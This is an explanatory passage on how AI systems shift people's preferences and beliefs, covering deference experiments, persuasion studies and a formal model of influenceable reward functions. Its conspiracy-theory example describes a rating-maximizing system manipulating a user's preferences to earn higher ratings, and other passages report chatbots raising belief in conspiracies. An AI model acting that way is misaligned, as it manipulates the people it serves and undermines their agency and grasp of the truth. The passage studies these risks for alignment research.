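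People may defer much more in their work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four steps, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, and more than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A learner trained on their choices would mistake the agent's leanings for the specialists' own, and asking the specialists for reasons would often not reveal the error.

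Changes that AI causes can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. These changes don't always bring people closer to the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase.

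### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions determine how they rate an AI system's actions, and those actions can change all three. The designer then has to decide whether to use the ratings of the person before the change or after it.

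In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him a believer. He would rate the first one he saw at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will therefore show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging every action by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts as a believer, the system will try to keep him believing. Retraining on newer feedback may not help, because by then Bob may ask to stay as he is.

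The length of a learner's memory involves a similar choice. A learner with a very short memory follows whatever people want now, including wants that the system has created, while one with a very long memory follows what they wanted before, even if they have since changed their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that satisfying people's stated preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or shapes what they want.

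One of the eight objectives uses the preferences people would have developed if the system had done nothing. Opinion series from before people used such systems show roughly how a population's views change without them. But Carroll and colleagues note that the way preferences develop without the system is not necessarily good, and that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people.

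A developer can also measure the natural path directly by randomly giving some users a version that does not adapt to them. If shocks last longer among users of the adaptive version, the adaptation is probably responsible. Detecting small effects would require a large experiment. On a single yes-or-no question, each group would need about 20,000 people for a one-percentage-point difference to equal two standard errors.
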